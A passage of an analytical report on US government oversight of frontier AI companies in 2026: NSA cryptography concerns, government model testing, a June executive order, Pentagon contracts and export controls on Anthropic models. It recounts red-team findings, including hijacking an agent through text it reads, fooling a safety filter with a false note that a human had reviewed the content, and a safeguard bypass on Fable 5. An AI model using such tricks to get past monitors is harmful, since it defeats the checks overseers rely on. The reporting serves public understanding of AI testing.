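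Accounts conflict on whether the NSA tried to stop the research. The *New York Times* reported on December 3 that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography work and leave anything further to a small team coordinating closely with the NSA (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. He writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. The NSA disputed the reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The matter remains open because the reports rely on unnamed people and the agency has an obvious interest in how they are received.

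The companies did not announce a pause. In their joint statement, they defend the testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This reads like a polite refusal to pause, though the companies did accept other limits. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and promised stronger safeguards to keep the models from helping with new attacks. They also brought the upgrade of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

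By then the companies had lost some control over the news. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than they expected. Altman seemed content with this. *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that he believed the government would "set the plan and the rules of engagement" for such work. He thought it was right for the government to decide "who sees what, when".

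The NSA may also have known more than the companies did. It says it is the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and it guards its code-breaking successes closely. Soghoian asks whether it had found these weaknesses earlier and kept them secret to use them. He has no evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified information could say. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but he thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself. If he is right, the government has no firm duty to tell companies what it already knows, even though it complains about learning things late from them.

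### What the government testers do

CAISI and UK AISI let governments check some of what the companies tell them. Both were founded around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023, under other names. They measure how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and they try to break the safeguards meant to make a model refuse such requests. UK AISI also studies whether a model could escape its developer's control.

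Neither body can force a company to hand over a model. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Beyond that, the company decides how much to show. In 2025 OpenAI let UK AISI test versions of its models with some safeguards removed and read the reasoning of the automated monitor meant to catch the testers' attacks. Testers with only a paying customer's access have to guess why an attack failed, which takes much longer.

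Testers with this kind of access have found problems the developers had missed. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent through text it reads, and the attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

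UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Government testers got harmful material past an automated filter at Anthropic by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it.

The public knows about these flaws largely because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to write about them after fixing them. The accounts make both companies look fairly good. A company would be less likely to write a blog post about a flaw it could not fix, or did not want to fix before a launch.

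### The June 2 order

The executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the NSA a central place in American testing. The abilities that most worry the government are in cyberattack and code-breaking, and the NSA employs far more people who do both than CAISI does. VandeHei goes further and says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities, but CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent suggests that this is an overstatement.

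The order assigned the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to build its classified tests, or benchmarks, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also lists NIST and the White House science office among the agencies involved. The agencies had 60 days, or until August 1 according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The NSA director then decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials.

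If a developer takes part and its model qualifies, the government asks for up to 30 days of access before the wider release. The order requires terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk that an insider leaks or misuses the model. These terms matter to a company because it is giving the government access to its most valuable product before any customer has paid for it.

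Like Project Glasswing, the order's early access for trusted partners gives defenders a head start, but it is part of a government framework.

If a company knew the benchmark questions, it could train its model to do badly on them or refuse them, and the score would no longer be a good measure of the model's ability. An adversary might also learn from the questions which attacks the NSA fears most. But because the benchmarks are secret, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible, or whether the agency applies it equally to a company the administration likes and one it has publicly fought with.

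The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had postponed a broader version in May. Officials cannot use this section to create a licensing system, but they keep the powers they already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days later.

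Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much administrative machinery it creates. Few companies are likely to refuse to lend the government their models, because they would still need its goodwill on exports and contracts.

OpenAI's Astra is the best-known model to go through a review since then, the one Altman praised to the commerce secretary. In early September OpenAI said Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to "trusted testers", a term distinct from the "trusted partners" in the June 2 order.

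VandeHei describes much stricter oversight in private. He reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He calls this something "like a secret regulatory regime", and he approves of it. He does not name the models, the officials who stopped them or the legal power they used, so the claim is hard to assess. If it is accurate, the government is doing in private roughly what the order says it does not authorise. A company might accept that to keep good relations with the government, but its customers and allied governments could not know why a model was never released.

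### Do the companies exaggerate?

It is reasonable to suspect that the companies' warnings are partly advertising, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling investors that the product is very good. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed its confidential filing on the day Trump signed the June 2 order.

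UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are the best check on this suspicion, because the institute does not sell models. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises of a kind that no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

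Anthropic's warning therefore had some basis. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it and lacked some of the protective software a real company would have. UK AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems.

The results give less support to the idea that Mythos was far ahead of every other model. Within weeks, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the same 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between two successes and Mythos's three means very little. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 widely while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to selected users. Anthropic was being unusually careful, getting unusual publicity for a level of ability that a competitor was about to match, or both.

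The December findings are harder to judge because no outsider has published a measurement. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts say there is no evidence AI has cracked modern encryption. The companies had not claimed that it had, and their statement played down the danger. Most of the alarm came from the NSA's advisory and online speculation. The NCSC's description of the discovery as "valid" is stronger evidence than either company's assurance, but it confirms only that the discovery is sound, not how close anyone is to a practical attack.

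Commercial interest can also push a company to say too little. A firm about to sell shares would rather not announce a flaw that delays its next product. Its engineers may also believe the flaw is harmless, as OpenAI's did with ChatGPT Agent until CAISI showed them a working attack.

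## What companies and governments need from each other

Governments get more from AI companies than early warning about new models. The Pentagon runs the companies' software on its classified networks, and the companies rely on the US government for export policy, permits and protection against foreign spies. Political scientists call this interdependence, meaning that each side would lose something if the relationship ended. The losses are seldom equal, and the side that would lose less can usually ask for more.

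### How dependence turns into power

The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument about trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Before the Second World War, Germany bought a large share of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgarian goods were a tiny part of Germany's imports, so ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. Hirschman called the power this gave Germany the "influence effect" and showed how a dominant state could arrange its trade to get it.

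In *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished the immediate cost of a break from the lasting cost. The opening chapter, *Interdependence in World Politics* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), defines sensitivity as the cost an outside change imposes before anyone changes policy in response, and vulnerability as the cost that remains after they adjust. Suppose two countries each import 35 percent of their oil, and the price jumps. Both suffer equally at first, but if one can switch to its own oil at moderate cost and the other has none, the second is much more vulnerable.

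Vulnerability therefore depends on what a party can fall back on if it stops dealing with the other. The volume of trade is a poor guide to this. When Keohane and Nye were writing, the United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but they would not call the country vulnerable without knowing how much time and money a substitute would take.

The theory is meant to cover companies as well as states. In one of its examples, an oil company's contract lets it set output and prices, so the host government's income depends on the company's decisions. The company looks stronger, but it loses its advantage once the government finds that it can withstand the consequences of changing the contract on its own. Much the same happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's contract restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully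 autonomous weapons, but those limits held only until the Pentagon decided that it could cope with switching suppliers.

Keohane and Nye argue that unequal dependence gives only a "first approximation" of each side's bargaining advantage, because the weaker party may care more about the issue and be more willing to suffer for it. Anthropic, for example, lost the Pentagon's business rather than drop its conditions, although the government had far more ways to hurt the company than the company had to hurt the government.

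*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines whole networks instead of pairs of states. Money and data tend to flow through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. A state with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

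A state needs legal institutions to make use of a hub on its territory. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make internet companies hand over information (the panopticon effect) but had no institutions for making them cut off other countries (the chokepoint effect). It does have such institutions for AI models, and the June 12 export controls on Anthropic were a very clear example of the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is harder to find, since government testers examine the models and not what foreign customers type into them.

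The theory does not apply to ordinary commodities with many suppliers, as Farrell and Newman say in a footnote. Frontier AI only partly fits this exception. A customer can switch companies with some effort but has only a few to choose from, and a foreign government that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI is still buying from a company under American law.

### What governments get from the companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It wanted to use the companies' "technology and talent", according to the announcement reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies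 agreed to build prototypes for combat, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the military now runs on its classified networks.

The Pentagon has since found more suppliers. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements for classified work with eight companies: the model developers OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI), along with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The War Department, the Trump administration's revived name for the Defense Department, lists them in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

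Most military users work with AI on an unclassified portal called GenAI.mil. It first offered Google's Gemini, then added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. By May, the Pentagon had reported that 1.3 million of its employees had used its AI tools in five months. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had offered only the quantity of use as evidence of success. She is right that the number of prompts does not measure the quality of the answers.

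An anonymous official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home said it can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The difference came partly from restrictions on GenAI.mil, which did not let the official build agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own) or connect the AI to an email inbox. A government can therefore buy a very good model and still get much less out of it than a private customer does.

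Civilian agencies use the same products. OpenAI says more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT. The company has also deployed its models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

Cyber defence is probably the most urgent need. In March 2026 Britain's NCSC reported that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated company break-in to completing more than half of it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that a full attempt cost about £65. Governments cannot hire enough people to answer attacks that cheap, so they want models to help find and repair security flaws. OpenAI gives government defenders a service, Daybreak Access, for studying malicious software and looking for vulnerabilities.

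Governments also need the companies' staff, because AI companies pay far more than federal pay scales allow. Under the contracts that Biddle describes, the companies deliver software and their engineers work closely with the military on how to use the models. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts.

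### What the companies get from governments

The companies cannot produce or buy most of what they want from the US government. Chip export policy is an example. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This slows the Chinese competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic but deprives the chipmaker Nvidia of customers, so the industry has no single view of the policy. The stakes are high because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

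Computing power needs electricity and buildings. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic asked for a national target of 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for big data centres. But the federal government controls only part of this, because local councils decide what a company may build on most private land, and state regulators have a large say over the electricity grid.

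Companies also want protection against theft. A spy might steal the model itself, and a competitor can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on its answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic can close such accounts, but only a government can sanction the people behind them or have counterintelligence officers pursue them.

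Companies have found it harder to get relief from conflicting state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, whose supporters said the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. It never became law, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The president can't grant this relief alone, since overriding state law generally takes an act of Congress.

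Government contracts bring AI companies some money and many users. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which buys for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT at $1 per agency. That price brings in almost no revenue, so OpenAI presumably wanted officials to get used to the product. In September 2026 GSA announced a new arrangement in which agencies pay a discounted price based on how much they use.

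The US government can choose among several AI companies, but each company has only one home government. OpenAI could in theory move abroad, but it would have to persuade its researchers to go too, and it would still need American chips and customers. If the two sides can't agree, the company therefore has much worse alternatives than the government does, even when its technology is far ahead of anything a government laboratory could make.

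### What $200 million says about dependence

The 2025 agreements sounded large. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. The ceiling of OpenAI's agreement is a small fraction of that:

$200 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.004, or 0.4 percent

OpenAI earns that much in about a day and a half. The company was smaller when it won the agreement in June 2025. Its annualised revenue was then about $10 billion, and the agreement's ceiling was about 2 percent of that.

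The 0.4 percent figure overstates OpenAI's income from the agreement because it is based on the ceiling, which is the most the Pentagon may spend. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department committed just under $2 million at the start. By March 31, 2026, the total was still $2.0 million, according to HigherGov, and the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027. OpenAI takes in $2 million roughly every 21 minutes. The company's later work on classified networks may come under other agreements, so this total may not include everything the military pays it.

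The calculation understates OpenAI's dependence on the government because it counts the government only as a customer. The government also decides who may buy chips, how quickly it issues federal permits and whether a model may go on sale abroad. The June 12 controls on Anthropic covered only two models and lasted 18 days. As an extreme illustration, an order that stopped all of OpenAI's sales for that long would cost the company about $2.5 billion in revenue, more than twelve times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement.

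The contract price understates the Pentagon's dependence too. The sum was tiny for a defence budget, but Anthropic had been the Pentagon's only supplier of AI for classified work. As with bauxite, doing without a product can be far more damaging than its price suggests.

### When one company can replace another

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said it was a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He pointed out that the lead in AI changes hands every month, so a department with one supplier could easily end up with a second-rate model. That is a sensible argument for having several suppliers, and it would apply equally to a sole supplier that had never set any conditions.

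The Pentagon had started arranging alternatives to Anthropic before it broke with the company. xAI agreed terms for classified work in February 2026, and OpenAI had an agreement by February 28, a few days before the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent reports that Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

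In Keohane and Nye's terms, the Pentagon was highly sensitive to losing Claude but proved much less vulnerable. It needed roughly six months to move most of its work, and Michael says military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision, and the Pentagon has not published what the move cost or how the replacements compare on particular tasks. Still, six months is short for replacing software that other contractors had built into their systems.

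Only three of the eight suppliers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, are obvious replacements for Claude. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide chips and cloud computing, and Reflection had not yet released a model to the public when Warren wrote in July. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", or being tied to one supplier. Warren cites a *New York Times* report that officials also hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Officials could have had both aims, since a second supplier gives any buyer more bargaining power with the first.

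A government could also run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this is the best protection against dependence, because a vendor cannot take back a model that the government already holds. He also claims that open models have caught up with the frontier. In cyberattack, at least, they have not. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. It finished UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. (The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get quite that performance.)

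Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had in UK AISI's tests in the spring. An open model can therefore give a government a fallback that is some months behind the leading models, which is adequate for summarising documents but much less so for defending against a well-equipped attacker. The US military would also have obvious reasons not to build its systems on a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.

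Building a frontier model from scratch is harder still. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a frontier model multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. If that continued, a government that spent two years building one would need four to twelve times what a frontier model costs today to match the leaders when it finished.

The companies would have a much stronger position if they acted together. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon could have accepted them, settled for a weaker model or tried to compel the companies by law. The other three did not insist, and Anthropic alone bore the consequences of its conditions. Each of the three had a commercial reason not to hold out, because a company that does so leaves the work to its competitors.

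Sometimes the government needs AI companies to act together. The NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research would have achieved little if Anthropic had stopped and OpenAI had carried on. Having interchangeable suppliers helps a government buy a capability but makes it harder to keep that capability from spreading.

Companies can coordinate publicly on some matters, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their joint December statement. Agreeing on which terms to accept from a customer is riskier. If competitors agreed to refuse the Pentagon's conditions, they could be breaking US antitrust law, and the federal government would decide whether to prosecute them.

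## How the United States took a released model offline with export controls

Export law was the US government's fastest way to control a frontier AI company in 2026. A single Commerce Department letter took Anthropic's two newest models off the market in under five hours, three days after their launch. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

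### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing members for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

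The government knew about the launch in advance. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other people on the company's side say only that officials did not object. Officials had told Anthropic that they would treat the release as the first test of the June 2 executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

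Relations were already poor because of a dispute over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic says the company cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

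Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on how that conversation arose. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the problem during a White House call about something else, while Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a person who says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, but the government acted only against Anthropic.

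The two sides describe Friday, June 12, differently. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". By this account, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily while Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". People close to Anthropic say there was no begging, and that in a call at about 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down without providing details of the threat.

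The accounts agree on the main point, that officials wanted Fable 5 offline that afternoon and Anthropic did not remove it. A 90-minute deadline would have expired at about 2:30 p.m., but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., so Anthropic had an afternoon to act, somewhat longer than the ultimatum implies.

Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. It did not restrict American users, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. Many of its customers had also built the models into their own software, and would have had to know the nationality of every employee whose request reached Fable 5. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

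### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, the White House's former senior adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Politico reports that officials had the NSA check Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If so, anyone with a subscription could have used abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

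Anthropic's response troubled officials as much as the flaw did. They had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb, and now he would not suspend a product with a known security problem. One person familiar with the government's thinking said the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Anthropic said the danger was minor. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. Its June 30 account added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.

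Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not chosen at random. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, although probably few of them had seen the evidence.

Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon found, because it named the models it tested and the government published nothing. But its tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report. A method that uncovers minor flaws in one program might do more damage if a skilled attacker used it, and the other five companies may have given officials information that Anthropic never saw.

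Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a disagreement about when a government should restrict a model, which more testing would not resolve. One approach is to restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, and the other is to restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. Hoefer's argument for the second is that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument is strong for trained parameters that someone could steal and copy, but weaker for a model running on the company's own servers. The company can switch that model off later, though any attack tools users had already made with it would remain.

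The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected users. The *Post*'s report about the enlarged access list explains this better, as does the copy of the letter that Reuters saw, in which Lutnick wrote of the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon's report probably triggered an order that part of the government already wanted. Some commentators also suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this.

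### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls are public and apply to every exporter.

An is-informed letter is a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense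 and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve these letters, and they did not review this one.

The order applied to people inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. Under that rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California is exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents, but the order still covered many of Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the order could have shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

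Lutnick cited two provisions:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the act** lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

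The order was lawful only if the models were items that the regulations cover, if letting people use them counted as exporting them, and if the two provisions could support a worldwide rule. Lawyers raised doubts about all three conditions.

### Why lawyers doubted it

A model's weights, or trained parameters, are the part that most resembles a conventional export. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models under export control in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, because they send questions to a server and get answers back. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

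The bureau's earlier opinions are the biggest obstacle. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown says the cloud-computing industry has relied on those opinions since, and they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because nothing has been revealed.

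The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that if this possibility does not make handing over object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should make access to the model a release.

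Congress also seemed to think the bureau lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control foreigners' remote use of American technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. It is not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

The geographical reach is even harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign national, whatever their country or occupation. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him about this in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and whether the department had skipped the consultation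 with other agencies and the public notice that accompany the power over emerging technologies.

Some of the other objections are weaker. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The regulations also exempt widely available software. But a company would have trouble arguing both that its customers never receive the model and that it has published it.

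### The government's best reply

The government could defend the order by pointing to the models' answers. Under the regulations, "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that help someone mount a cyberattack. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for a user in Moscow, that code has left the United States, as it would have if an engineer had emailed it. The opinions of 2009 to 2014 were written before any software could produce such code on request.

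It could also point to distillation, since Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of copying Claude that way. A competitor that asks a model millions of questions may obtain much of what export law is supposed to keep from it, even without access to the weights.

The worldwide scope also has a reasonable defence. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so the remaining danger was that a Chinese or Russian agency would gain access through an intermediary elsewhere. A licence requirement limited to those two countries would not have caught a front company in Singapore. But an agency could use a front company in Delaware almost as easily, and the order did not apply to American customers.

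These arguments could justify controls on hacking-related answers or on bulk use that looks like distillation, but they are much weaker grounds for stopping a Canadian from using Fable 5 to draft a contract. Rozenshtein, who considers the legal framework "facially plausible", says a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The legal case therefore depends on the same disputed facts about the bypass. Lutnick's letter did not strengthen that case, because it targeted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answers.

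### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the act, and it asked the court to cancel the order and stop its enforcement.

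Legion would have had a difficult case even with good arguments about remote access. The act exempts most export-control decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff usually has to argue that the department had no such power at all or that it violated the Constitution.

No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The Commerce Department can still make the same legal claim against another company, and an order that lasts only a few weeks may again end before a court rules on it.

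### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic, which had the most to lose, had senior technical staff in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and they met Commerce officials the next day to negotiate. The first round of talks failed. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials demanded safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no AI company can currently build.

Lutnick relaxed the controls on June 26. His second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). The controls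 on Fable 5 stayed in place. Allowing Mythos 5 back first, although it had fewer safeguards, makes sense if the government's main concern was knowing who the users were.

The third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the undertakings that Lutnick said Anthropic had given:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
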